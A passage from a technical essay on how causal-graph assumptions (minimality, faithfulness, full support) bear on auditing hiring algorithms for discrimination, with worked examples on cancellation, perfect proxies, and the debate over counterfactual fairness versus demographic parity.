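- Ŷ comes last, so no arrow leaves it;
- every combination of input values has positive probability, a property called full support;
- the graph satisfies the Markov condition and minimality.

The graph then contains the arrow A → Ŷ exactly when Ŷ depends on A given X. For an output that is either "accept" or "reject" and an attribute with two values, this means that

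P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, X = x) ≠ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, X = x)

for at least one setting x of the other inputs.

If the graph has no arrow from A to Ŷ, all of Ŷ's parents are in X. Since Ŷ has no descendants, the Markov condition then makes it independent of A and the remaining inputs, taken together, given those parents. Ŷ is therefore also independent of A given all of X. So if Ŷ depends on A given X in the records, the graph must have an arrow from A to Ŷ.

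The converse requires minimality. Suppose the graph contains A → Ŷ, and let S be Ŷ's other parents. By the test for a single arrow, the acceptance rate differs between the groups at some setting s of those parents. Once we know A and S, the inputs that are not parents of Ŷ make no further difference to the rate. Let r be any values of these inputs. By full support, both groups contain applicants with the values s and r. In each group, these applicants have the same acceptance rate as the group has at s, so their rates differ between the groups. Therefore Ŷ depends on A given X.

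Only the last step uses full support, which guarantees that we can find people from both groups who are alike in every other input. This would be impossible if one of those inputs were a perfect proxy for group.

An auditor can apply the rule without knowing which inputs the program uses. The auditor conditions on all of them, and including some that the program ignores does no harm. The direction of the arrows among the inputs doesn't matter either, so the auditor doesn't need to know whether group affects qualification or the two share a cause that is itself among the inputs. However, the records must show the inputs as they were when the program ran. If a refusal lowers an applicant's credit score and the lender's file contains the new score, the file holds a consequence of the output instead of an input.

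### When the output is a function of the inputs

Rules 1 and 2 always give applicants with the same inputs the same result, so we can write the output of either rule as Ŷ = f(A, X). With full support, Ŷ is independent of A given X exactly when f never varies with A, meaning that f(a, x) = f(a′, x) for every x and every pair of values a and a′.

Suppose f never varies with A. Then X alone determines the output, so among applicants with the same x, each output has probability 1 or 0, whatever their group. Ŷ is therefore independent of A given X.

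Suppose instead that f(a, x) and f(a′, x) differ for some x, and let ŷ = f(a, x). Full support ensures that there are applicants with A = a and X = x, and applicants with A = a′ and X = x. The output is ŷ with probability 1 in the first group and probability 0 in the second, so Ŷ depends on A given X.

Together with the rule for a classifier, this result lets us determine from the code, rather than from probabilities, whether the arrow A → Ŷ is present. It is present exactly when changing A can change the program's output for some fixed setting of the other inputs.

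We now apply the rule to the first employer. Of its applicants, 30% are qualified members of group 0, 20% are unqualified members of group 0, 15% are qualified members of group 1 and 35% are unqualified members of group 1. None of these shares is zero, so the inputs have full support.

| Applicants | Rule 1, group 0 | Rule 1, group 1 | Rule 2, group 0 | Rule 2, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
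| Unqualified | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Rule 1 treats the groups alike in each of the first two rows, so its graph has no arrow from A to Ŷ, even though the rule accepts group 0 twice as often as group 1.

Rule 2 treats unqualified applicants differently depending on their group, so its graph needs the arrow. Without it, the factorisation would use the acceptance rate for all unqualified applicants, which is 0.20/0.55, or about 36%. Unqualified applicants from group 1 whom the employer accepts would then make up 0.35 × 0.36, or about 13%, of all applicants, but their true share is zero. The arrow X → Ŷ has to stay too, because qualification determines the outcome within group 1.

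These answers don't depend on how many applicants of each kind there are. Whether f varies with A is a fact about the program, so the answer is the same for any two populations with full support. Acceptance rates, however, can change with the population. Rule 1 doesn't use group for either employer, but it produces a gap of 30 percentage points for the first and none for the second, whose two groups are equally qualified.

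We can show that a deterministic program uses group by finding just two applicants from different groups with identical other inputs and different results. Showing that it doesn't is harder, because we need to know that no such pair is possible. With twenty yes-or-no inputs besides group, there are more than a million combinations of those inputs for which results might differ between groups.

### Why the true graph should be minimal

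An auditor who concludes that Rule 1 does not use group relies on minimality, because the graph with the extra arrow fits the records equally well. The auditor needs a reason to believe the smaller graph is correct.

One possible reason is simplicity. For the first employer, the graph A → X → Ŷ needs five numbers: one for the share of applicants in group 1, two for the qualification rates in the two groups, and two for the acceptance rates with and without the qualification. Adding A → Ŷ raises the total to seven, because the acceptance rate then needs a separate entry for each combination of group and qualification. The two extra numbers duplicate existing ones. Teh and colleagues make a similar point about models in which each variable is a function of its parents and noise. If the graph is minimal, we cannot remove an argument from any function and still generate the same probabilities.

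Simplicity is sometimes hard to define when two graphs have very different arrows. Lam shows that a graph with fewer arrows can need more parameters than one with more arrows. Deleting an arrow from a graph avoids this problem because it reduces both counts. But a simpler description isn't always true, and a person turned down for a job may reasonably ask why a preference for simpler descriptions should count as evidence that the employer did not discriminate.

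Lam separates two readings of conditions like minimality. The methodological reading is a rule that researchers should reject any graph that lacks the property, while the ontological reading is a claim that the true causal graph has it. In *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, Lin and Zhang (2018) defend the methodological reading of Pearl's version of minimality, which they write "need not be understood as a metaphysical principle". They see it as a preference for causal theories that explain as many independences as possible, and try to show that this preference helps researchers find the truth.

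Lin and Zhang start from the fact that graphs with different implications can fit the same probabilities. If we assume only the Markov condition and independent observations, no method of learning from data can reach the truth in every case. They therefore set out what the best methods could still achieve. As the data grow, such a method should settle on the truth for almost all the probabilities that each graph allows. No other method should succeed in all the same cases and more. Its chance of error should also stay low under small changes in the probabilities. Lin and Zhang prove that some methods meet this standard, and that every such method fails whenever the true graph is not Pearl-minimal. A researcher who wants these benefits must therefore proceed as if Pearl-minimality were true.

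Since every graph with a removable arrow also violates Pearl-minimality, the result supports deleting such arrows. However, if group affects qualification, Rule 3's correct graph is minimal but not Pearl-minimal, because the false graph A → X ← Ŷ also fits the records and implies the equal acceptance rates. Methods of the kind that Lin and Zhang recommend would therefore reject the correct graph. Teh and colleagues argue that researchers must combine Pearl-minimality with something else, such as background knowledge, to learn causes without assuming faithfulness. The order of events in hiring is such background knowledge, and once we use it, the weaker, deletion-based condition is enough.

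### The argument from intervention

Zhang and Spirtes (2011), in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, offer a different kind of reason. They argue that minimality follows from the Markov condition and the interventionist account of causation, on which causes are means of changing their effects, provided every combination of values has positive probability. On their view, minimality is therefore not an extra assumption about simplicity.

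The starting point is Woodward's definition of a direct cause. In the wording that Eberhardt quotes, interventions both change the cause and hold all the other variables fixed. Suppose, then, that the true causal graph contains the arrow V → W. By the definition, there are two values v and v′, and some setting of the other variables, such that

P(w | do(v), do(others)) ≠ P(w | do(v′), do(others)).

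In a causal Bayesian network, setting W's parents from outside does not change W's conditional probabilities given their values. The two probabilities in the inequality are therefore P(w | v, r) and P(w | v′, r), where r is the setting of W's other parents. Both combinations of parent values can occur, so the records contain the same two conditional probabilities. They differ, so W depends on V given W's other parents, and by the test for a single arrow we can't delete V → W. The same reasoning applies to every arrow, so the true graph is minimal.

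The argument uses strict positivity only to ensure that the relevant combinations of W's parents occur. For arrows into Ŷ, full support among the inputs is therefore enough, and Rules 1 and 2 have it. This lets the argument cover deterministic rules, which violate strict positivity. Under Rule 1, for instance, the probability of being qualified and rejected is zero.

This gives the auditor a better answer than simplicity does. If A → Ŷ means that changing group could change the output or its probabilities with the other inputs held fixed, then when changing group makes no difference at any setting of those inputs, group is not a cause in the graph's sense, even an undetected one. The same idea underlies the Stanford Encyclopedia's convention that an input is not a parent of the output if the program reads it but ignores it.

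Woodward's definition yields minimality, and Gebharter and Schurz prove that, under certain conditions, minimality also yields Woodward's definition. They add a switch to the graph for every variable except the effect under study. A switch leaves its variable alone when off and forces it to take a chosen value when on. Suppose suitable switches exist and the enlarged graphs satisfy the Markov condition and minimality. Then V → W is in the graph exactly when, in some such enlargement, turning on V's switch makes a difference to W while the other switches hold everything else fixed. Gebharter and Schurz restrict their result to variables for which such switches exist, partly because Glymour doubts that anyone could intervene on sex or race in the required way. They also extend it to interventions that only shift a variable's probabilities. A switch is easy to imagine for the entry that a program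 reads in its "group" field, since someone can type in a different value.

Someone who thinks a thing can be a cause without changing any probabilities will not accept the interventionist argument. Suppose a program draws a number from 1 to 100 for each qualified applicant. It accepts members of group 0 if the number is 50 or lower and members of group 1 if it is 51 or higher. Every qualified applicant has a 50% chance of acceptance, so Ŷ is independent of A given X, and the minimal graph of these three variables has no arrow from A to Ŷ. Yet for any particular draw, changing a qualified applicant's group would reverse the result. If we add the draw to the graph as another input, the output depends on group given the other inputs, and the arrow appears. So when a program uses random numbers and the graph leaves them out, a missing arrow shows that group does not alter anyone's chances, but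 it doesn't show that the code ignores group.

The argument also fails where certain combinations of inputs never occur. Zhang and Spirtes accept that minimality itself can then be false, as it can when some variables determine others. In those cases the true graph may contain an arrow that we could delete without breaking the Markov condition. They still see a pragmatic justification for minimality, because they think we should judge methods of inferring causal graphs partly by how people will later use the graphs to reason about what would happen under other conditions. This probably doesn't help an auditor much, because the auditor wants to know what the program would do with exactly the combinations missing from the records.

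## When the probabilities mislead about what an algorithm uses

Rule 3 accepts every qualified member of group 1 but only a random half of the qualified members of group 0. It uses group as an input, yet it accepts 30% of each group because two influences of group on the output cancel. Records can also mislead when one input is an exact copy of another, because they contain no cases showing what the program does when the two differ.

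*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2021) lists cancelling paths, deterministic functions, and the exclusive-or pattern of the crossed rule among the ways faithfulness can fail. The first two are a particular concern with designed predictors, because designers sometimes create cancellation on purpose and personal data often contain variables that nearly duplicate one another.

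### Rule 3 and its false graph

Suppose that group affects qualification. The true graph for Rule 3 then has the arrows A → X, A → Ŷ and X → Ŷ. It is minimal because each arrow passes the test for a single arrow. A → X has to stay because the qualification rates differ between the groups. A → Ŷ has to stay because, among the qualified, the acceptance rate is 0.5 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. X → Ŷ has to stay because, within each group, the employer accepts at least some of the qualified and none of the unqualified.

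However, the graph is not faithful. It joins every pair of variables and so implies no independences, but A and Ŷ are independent in the records. The graph A → X ← Ŷ implies that independence, because X is a collider on the only path between them. Its factorisation is P(A) × P(Ŷ) × P(X | A, Ŷ). In the last factor, the probability of being qualified is 1 for everyone the employer accepts, 3/7 for those it rejects from group 0, and 0 for those it rejects from group 1.

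| Applicants | True share | Product from A → X ← Ŷ |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, qualified, accepted | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 |
| Group 0, qualified, rejected | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 3/7 |
| Group 0, unqualified, rejected | 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 4/7 |
| Group 1, qualified, accepted | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 |
| Group 1, unqualified, rejected | 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 |

The products equal the true shares, so the false graph satisfies the Markov condition. The false graph also implies an independence that the true graph does not, so the true graph is not Pearl-minimal.

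Read causally, the false graph means that the employer's decision affects whether applicants are qualified and that group does not influence the decision. The records are consistent with this. We can reject the graph only because we know that applicants earned the qualification before the employer decided. Once we require Ŷ to come last, we must restore the arrow A → Ŷ to account for the dependence of Ŷ on A among the qualified.

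Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, discuss the same pattern in an invented medical table that Simpson published in 1951. Among the men, 8 of 13 treated patients and 4 of 7 untreated patients survived. Among the women, 12 of 27 treated patients and 2 of 5 untreated patients survived. The treatment seems to help both sexes, but overall exactly half of the treated and half of the untreated survived. The only graph faithful to these numbers is treatment → sex ← survival. We reject it because of what the variables mean, since neither treatment nor survival determines a patient's sex.

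### When the records reveal a cancellation

Some failures of faithfulness can be detected from the probabilities. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, call a failure detectable if the probabilities are not faithful to any graph. In one of their examples, a bell rings more often when two fair coins differ than when they match. This example has the same pattern of independences as the crossed rule, and no graph of three variables implies exactly that pattern. An auditor with the crossed rule's records could therefore tell that faithfulness had failed. The auditor could not tell this from Rule 3's records, because they are faithful to the false graph.

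Zhang and Spirtes prove that, if the Markov condition and minimality hold, every undetectable failure of faithfulness involves a triangle (three variables all joined to one another) and some cancellation within it. Rule 3's graph is such a triangle. Lin and Zhang accordingly describe Pearl-minimality as the untestable part of faithfulness. The crossed rule's graph has this property, but Rule 3's graph does not.

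Recording one more variable can remove the triangle from the graph. Suppose group affects qualification only through schooling. In group 0, 80% of applicants went to a good school, compared with 20% in group 1. Of those who went to a good school, 70% obtained the qualification, compared with 20% of the others. The qualification rates are then 0.6 and 0.3, as before, and Rule 3 still accepts 30% of each group.

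An auditor who also has the school records can show that faithfulness is false without using the order of events. Three pairs of variables are dependent whatever else we condition on: group and school, school and qualification, and qualification and output. Every other pair is independent for some choice of what to condition on. If faithfulness held, the graph would be a chain, group – school – qualification – output, with the directions of the arrows still unknown. School can't be a collider, because group and qualification become independent once we condition on school. Qualification can't be one either, because school and output become independent once we condition on qualification and group. With no colliders, the chain would be an open path, and faithfulness would require group and output to be dependent, but they are independent.

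### Why training produces exact balances

Spirtes and colleagues prove that, in linear models, exact balances have probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. This is because the coefficients that produce zero correlations that the graph does not require form a set of measure zero.

In the hiring example, let q be the share of qualified applicants from group 0 that the employer accepts. The acceptance rates, 0.6q for group 0 and 0.3 for group 1, are equal only if q = 0.5. A value of q drawn at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5. But a training procedure that adjusts q to minimize the gap between the rates will arrive at 0.5 from any starting point. The theorem is correct, but its assumption about how the numbers arise doesn't fit a program trained for demographic parity. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise write that violations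 of faithfulness emerge "naturally when designing predictors".

Zhang and Spirtes discuss a similar objection about thermostats. Whether the furnace is on now affects the temperature over the next few minutes but not much later, because the thermostat corrects for it. They show that this failure is detectable. They regard exact cancellation in a triangle as unlikely, but note an exception when policymakers steer the economy towards a target. An employer aiming for equal acceptance rates seems closer to that exception.

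Training on a finite sample usually leaves a small gap, but an auditor would struggle to detect it. If q is 0.51, the acceptance rates are 30.6% and 30%. With 1,000 applicants from each group, chance alone commonly produces gaps of about two percentage points. An auditor would need roughly 47,000 applicants from each group for a gap of 0.6 points to be twice its standard error. Zhang and Spirtes describe the general difficulty that faithfulness allows arbitrarily weak dependences. However many records the auditor has, some values of q would make the gap too small to detect. Comparing only qualified applicants is far easier, because a few dozen people are enough to distinguish acceptance rates of 51% and 100%.

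The balance also depends on the population. If the employer applied Rule 3 to two groups that were each half qualified, it would accept 25% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. The code would be the same, but the acceptance rates would now show that it treats the groups differently.

### Reading a proxy in order to cancel it

Kilbertus and colleagues also design a predictor that cancels the influence of a proxy. They distinguish the protected attribute from proxies such as a name or the language someone speaks at home, partly because it is easier to imagine changing a proxy from outside. For them a proxy is a descendant of A that we label as one because we think it should not affect the prediction. A predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination based on P if

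P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

Suppose A affects both a proxy P and a feature X, and P also affects X. For example, P might be the average income of the neighbourhood where an applicant grew up, and X a test score that better-funded schools raise. In the linear version,

P = α_P A + N_P,

X = α_X A + βP + N_X,

Ŷ = λ_P P + λ_X X.

N_P and N_X are independent noise terms, the α's and β measure the strength of the effects, and the designer chooses λ_P and λ_X. To find the influence of P, we set it to p and substitute the equation for X into the one for Ŷ:

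Ŷ = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X(α_X A + N_X).

The output has the same distribution for every p only if λ_P + λ_X β = 0, so λ_P has to be −λ_X β. Writing λ for λ_X, the predictor becomes

Ŷ = λ(X − βP).

If each extra thousand dollars of neighbourhood income adds two points to the test score, the program subtracts two points per thousand, so it needs the proxy P as an input. A program without P would use λX, which still contains the proxy's contribution λβP. Deleting a proxy from the inputs removes its influence only when the proxy doesn't affect the other features.

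The true graph has the arrow P → Ŷ because applicants with the same test score from different neighbourhoods receive different outputs. But P cancels out of the final formula, leaving Ŷ = λ(α_X A + N_X), so P and Ŷ are independent among applicants from the same group. The graph does not imply this independence, so faithfulness fails. An auditor who compared applicants within each group without considering their test scores would wrongly conclude that the program ignores neighbourhood.

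If the auditor pools the groups instead, P and Ŷ are usually dependent, because A affects both. P does not cause this dependence. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) explains that observing all of a program's inputs gives the same output probabilities as setting them all, but the probabilities may differ when we observe or set only one input. Observing one input, unlike setting it, also gives information about the others.

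The designer faces the same problem in estimating β. A regression of X on P alone gives the slope

β + α_X α_P Var(A)/Var(P),

which equals β only if A does not affect P or does not affect X. If α_X and α_P are both positive, the slope is too large, and a program that used it would subtract too much and penalise applicants from rich neighbourhoods. To get the cancellation right, the designer needs the causal graph as well as the data.

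Even the correct predictor leaves A's other influence on the test score in place. This reflects what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint, on which every path from A to the output is acceptable unless it goes through a proxy. Tschantz finds no single accepted meaning of "proxy discrimination". The definitions he compares variously require that the proxy be associated with the protected attribute, that the output depend on the proxy, that the program not use the attribute itself, or that the output differ between groups. Someone who objects to any program that reads a proxy would object to λ(X − βP), even though it reads P to remove P's influence.

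### A perfect proxy

When two inputs are always equal, even comparing people with the same qualifications may not show what the code does. Suppose a country drafts all men and no women into military service. An employer records sex as A (1 for men) and service as X (1 for those who served), so X always equals A. The employer's program accepts an applicant only if A and X are both 1.

Every applicant in the file is either a man who served or a woman who did not. The program accepts all the men and rejects all the women. Four different programs would produce this file.

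| Program accepts if | A = 0, X = 0 | A = 1, X = 1 | A = 1, X = 0 (never occurs) | A = 0, X = 1 (never occurs) | Uses sex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and X are both 1 | reject | accept | reject | reject | yes |
| A or X is 1 | reject | accept | accept | accept | yes |
| A is 1 | reject | accept | accept | reject | yes |
| X is 1 | reject | accept | reject | accept | no |

The employer's actual program is in the first row, and its true graph has the arrows A → X, A → Ŷ and X → Ŷ. If we delete A → Ŷ, the Markov condition still holds, because service determines the output in every record. If we delete X → Ŷ instead, the condition still holds, because sex also determines the output in every record. We can't delete both, because the output would then have to be independent of sex and service, and it isn't. The true graph is therefore not minimal. Two minimal graphs fit the records equally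 well, and only one has the arrow from sex to the output.

Interventions show that both arrows belong in the graph. If we set X to 1 and change A from 1 to 0, the program switches from accepting to rejecting. The same happens if we set A to 1 and change X from 1 to 0. But if we hold X at 0, the program rejects everyone and A appears to have no effect. This is why Gebharter and Schurz require interventions that can force every variable to take each of its values, since a real cause could otherwise appear to have no effect.

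The relation between the inputs causes the problem, not the program's determinism, since Rule 1 is also deterministic and its graph is minimal. Zhang and Spirtes's argument from intervention for minimality fails here because it needs P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, X = 1), the acceptance rate for women who served, which cannot be calculated from the records because there are no such women.

Their pragmatic defence of minimality is based on how a graph will later be used, so its value in this example depends on what somebody wants to predict. Assume half the applicants are men. Both minimal graphs correctly predict what would happen if we changed applicants' sex and let service follow, so the missing arrow does no harm. But if the country started drafting women too, X would be 1 for everyone. The program would still reject the women and accept half of all applicants, while the graph A → X → Ŷ predicts that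 it would accept everyone. The other minimal graph, X ← A → Ŷ, gets this right but fails if the country abolishes the draft. It predicts that the program would still accept half the applicants, when it would accept nobody.

With the true graph, we can't answer either question from the records alone, because each calculation needs an acceptance rate for people who don't exist. This partly supports the pragmatic defence, since the extra arrow adds nothing to what we can calculate. But the true graph doesn't give a wrong answer either, and an auditor would be better off with no answer than with a wrong one that seems certain.

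A few exceptions in the data may not be enough to tell us whether the program uses sex. If the army exempts some men and the program rejects them, we can rule out the second and third programs in the table. That leaves the first, which uses sex, and the fourth, which does not, and we need women who volunteered to tell them apart. If the program accepts the exempt men, it must use sex, because the second and third programs both do.

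Exact copies like this one are easy to notice. A bigger problem is probably that, as Tschantz notes, several features that don't look like proxies individually can together recreate the protected attribute. Full support then fails for the combination even though no single input is a perfect proxy. When a learning algorithm trains on such data, some programs that use the attribute and some that don't will fit the training examples equally well.

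### The same probabilities and opposite verdicts

Cancellation and perfect proxies both appear in a theorem that Kilbertus and colleagues prove about the limits of observational criteria. The theorem uses resolving variables, which are variables that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. In their example, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department their admission rate was slightly higher than the men's. Someone who regards choice of department as the applicant's own business would treat it as a resolving variable.

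An output shows unresolved discrimination if some directed path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because it treats every path as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. If we count qualification as resolving, Rule 1 has no unresolved discrimination. Rule 3 does, because of its arrow A → Ŷ, although the false graph for Rule 3 would show none.

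Removing unresolved influence can require a program to read the protected attribute itself. Let E be a resolving variable that takes the place of P in the linear equations above, so that X = α_X A + βE + N_X. With E held fixed, A still influences the output through the term λ_X α_X A. A designer whose program can't read A has to drop X altogether, which also removes the acceptable influence that runs from A through E to X. If the program may read A, it can use

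Ŷ = λ_E E + λ_X(X − α_X A),

where A now influences the output only through E. By the letter of the definition this predictor still has unresolved discrimination, since the arrow A → Ŷ bypasses E. But the procedure that Kilbertus and colleagues use to construct it checks whether setting A changes the output while E is held to a fixed distribution, and by that standard the predictor passes.

They prove in Theorem 1 that no observational criterion can in general determine whether the predictor that makes the best use of the available information has unresolved discrimination, even if we know the joint probabilities of A, Y and the features and have already decided which variables are resolving. The same holds for the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

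The proof uses two graphs from Hardt, Price and Srebro and equations that give both graphs the same probabilities. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

| Variable | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or −1, each with probability ½ | the same |
| X₁ | normal with variance 1 and mean A + 1 or A − 1, with probabilities σ(2A) and σ(−2A) | A + X₂ |
| Y | 1 with probability σ(2X₁), otherwise −1 | 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise −1 |
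| X₂ | X₁ − A | normal with variance 1 and mean Y |
| Best score for predicting Y | X₁ | A + X₂ |

In Case 1, A affects X₁, which affects the outcome Y. For example, a borrower's savings (X₁) affect whether they repay a loan (Y). In Case 2, A affects Y, which affects X₂. For example, a patient's illness (Y) affects the result of a later blood test (X₂).

The probabilities match in the two cases. Since X₂ = X₁ − A in both, we only have to compare A, X₁ and Y. A has the same distribution in both. In Case 2, X₁ is A + Y plus standard normal noise, so its mean is A + 1 with probability σ(2A) and A − 1 otherwise, as in Case 1. The probability of Y = 1 given A and X₁ is σ(2X₁) by definition in Case 1. In Case 2, the odds of Y = 1 given A are e^(2A), and observing X₂ multiplies them by e^(2X₂). The odds are then e^(2(A + X₂)) = e^(2X₁), so the probability is again σ(2X₁).

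Suppose we decide that X₁ is resolving. Consider two people with X₂ = 0.5, one with A = 1 and the other with A = −1. In both cases their scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so the probabilities that Y = 1 are 95% and 27%. In Case 1 the predictor uses X₁, so all of A's influence passes through a resolving variable. In Case 2 the predictor uses A and X₂, and it adds 1 to the first person's score and subtracts 1 from the second's because of their group. It therefore has unresolved discrimination, although the records are the same as in Case 1.

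Despite the theorem, records can sometimes settle the matter. The two graphs imply different independences, and both sets hold at once only for special parameter values. The graph in Case 1 implies that Y is independent of A given X₁, and the graph in Case 2 implies that X₂ is independent of A given Y. If we change the equation for X₂ in Case 1 to X₁ − cA, the mean of X₂ given A and Y becomes Y + (1 − c)A, which depends on A unless c = 1. For any other value of c, the records violate the Markov condition for the graph in Case 2, so an auditor can rule that graph out. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs a failure of faithfulness, and that with faithfulness the independences would determine the graph up to others that imply the same independences.

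Someone with access to the code can settle the verdict on the best predictor even without faithfulness. Because X₁ = A + X₂ exactly, the records can't show whether a program reads X₁ or adds A to X₂, but the code can. If the program reads only X₁, every path from A to the output passes through the resolving variable, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. A designer in Case 2 could even avoid the charge by having the program read X₁ instead, without changing anyone's score. This suggests that the decision to treat X₁ as resolving needs more scrutiny in Case 2, where X₁ is just a test result with group added to it.

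The code is less useful for the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds, which reads only X₂ in both cases. If we count the outcome Y as a resolving variable, this predictor has no unresolved discrimination in Case 2, where all of A's influence on X₂ passes through Y, but it does in Case 1, where none of that influence passes through Y. The predictor's code is the same in both cases, so the auditor has to find out where X₂ came from. If another program calculated X₂ as X₁ − A, that program's code will show this. If X₂ is a measurement of people, it would help to know whether Y was already settled at the time of measurement.

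## What the conditions imply for definitions of fairness

Whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination depends on which paths A's influence takes to the output. Counterfactual fairness covers all the paths together, but applies to one person at a time. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

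for every output y, every combination of recorded values x and a, and every other value a′ of the protected attribute. Ŷ_{A←a′} is the output the person would have received if their attribute had been a′. Both sides condition on the same record, so the definition compares a person with the same person in another group, not with somebody else.

The right-hand side takes three steps to calculate. We use the record to update our beliefs about the person's background factors, set A to a′, and work out what follows. In the hiring example, suppose that group affects qualification and that a number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, represents every other obstacle an applicant faces. Members of group 0 qualify if U is at most 0.6, and members of group 1 only if it is at most 0.3. If an applicant from group 0 is qualified, we learn that their U is at most 0.6. If they had belonged to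 group 1, they would have qualified only if U was at most 0.3, which has a probability of one half given what we learned. Rule 1 therefore accepts this applicant with probability 1 but would have accepted them with probability one half as a member of group 1, so it is not counterfactually fair even though it doesn't use A.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if all its inputs are non-descendants of A. Setting A to a new value can change only A and its descendants, so the predictor's inputs and output stay the same. A rule that accepted applicants on the basis of U would qualify, but employers can't observe U. Kusner and colleagues propose using a causal model to estimate U from each person's record, then training the predictor on the estimates.

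A counterfactually fair algorithm often has to use the protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* gives an example in which aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that ignores race and sets prices by colour alone would unfairly overcharge them. In a linear model, colour preference is X = αA + βU, where A is race and U is aggression. An insurer that knows both race and colour preference can calculate U as (X − αA)/β and charge for aggression only.

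*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) describes a predictor that averages the scores a person would get with and without a disability. Suppose the disability would lower anyone's exam score by 10 points, and two candidates both score 70, one of whom has the disability. The candidate with the disability would have scored 80 without it, so the predictor gives that candidate 75. The other candidate would have scored 60 with the disability, so the predictor gives that candidate 65. Silva offers this example in reply to Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who had argued that a counterfactually fair predictor could treat an exceptional disabled candidate as merely average. Whether it does so depends on the causal model used.

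### When it implies equal acceptance rates

If A has no parents and the graph leaves out no common causes, the Markov condition makes A independent of its non-descendants. A predictor built from those non-descendants is also independent of A, so it satisfies demographic parity. In Silva's example graph, A → X ← U → Ŷ, the collider X blocks the only path from A to Ŷ.

The result fails if some other path connects A to the predictor's inputs. Suppose group and qualification are connected only by a shared cause. Then X is not a descendant of A, so Rule 1 is counterfactually fair, but it still accepts 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. Selection can also open a path if people enter the file partly because of their group and partly because of U.

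Some counterfactually fair predictors use descendants of A in such a way that the influences cancel, as the insurer's does. A different proof covers these. For people in group a, we average the definition over all their recorded values x, which gives

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a).

If A is independent of the background factors, the people in group a would have received the same mix of outputs in group a′ as the people who actually belong to a′:

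P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′).

The acceptance rates in the two groups are therefore equal.

### Are the two definitions equivalent?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, give this averaging proof and also argue for the converse. They take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, define its output as the "latent variable" U, and construct a second predictor that outputs U. Demographic parity makes U independent of A, and because U has no arrow from A, changing A does not change the second predictor's output. They conclude that any predictor with demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification.

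Silva replies that they have treated a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. For example, Rule 3 accepts 30% of each group, so their construction lets us call its decision U and declare that group has no effect on it. But the rule is certain to accept a qualified member of group 1, while nobody in group 0 has more than a 50% chance. Changing the group of the qualified applicant from group 1 would at least halve their chance of acceptance, whatever we assume about how group affects qualification.

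In Silva's counterexample, even a full description of the records and the program does not determine whether the program is counterfactually fair. Suppose test scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the mean is 60 in group 0 and 50 in group 1. A program outputs the number of standard deviations by which an applicant's score exceeds their own group's mean, so the outputs have the same distribution in both groups. An applicant from group 0 who scores 80 receives an output of 2. Their output if they had been in group 1 depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores that the same person would get as a member of each group. If ρ is 1, they would have scored 70 and again received 2. If ρ is 0.5, their output would have been 1 on average. The program is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1, and no data can determine ρ because nobody takes the test as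 a member of both groups.

Rosenblatt and Witter recommend much the same program. Two of their three benchmark methods enforce demographic parity in simple ways, one of them by rescaling each group's scores to a common mean and spread. In their experiments, both outperformed three published methods for counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that they implemented one of the published methods by merely dropping the protected attribute, which is nearly the opposite of what its designers intended.

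Silva accepts that the definitions can coincide under strong causal assumptions. Suppose the score is X = A + ε, where ε is the same for a person whichever group they belong to, and A and ε are independent normal variables. Then a linear predictor that is independent of A must be a function of X − A, which equals ε, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. This result depends on the equation fixing ρ at 1.

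Silva seems to be right about the definitions themselves. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they are free to choose the causal model, and they cite an earlier result that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified the model. Choosing a convenient model does not help an auditor, who wants to know the actual causes. The direction they prove correctly is still useful, because it means that unequal acceptance rates show a predictor is not counterfactually fair, provided that A has no common causes with the background factors and selection has not distorted the records. Equal rates do not show that the predictor is counterfactually fair.

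### Which group criterion fits which setting

The appropriate test can also be a criterion other than demographic parity. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, match counterfactual fairness to a different group criterion in each of three settings. They assume that nothing in the graph causes A, that the graph is faithful, and that the association between A and Y is "purely spurious". The last assumption means that, once we know A, all the information the features carry about Y is in W, the part of the features that A does not affect.

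| Setting | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Error in measuring Y | Race affects whether a crime is prosecuted, but not whether it happens | Demographic parity |
| Selection on Y | Disease and social status both affect who has laboratory tests | Equalized odds |
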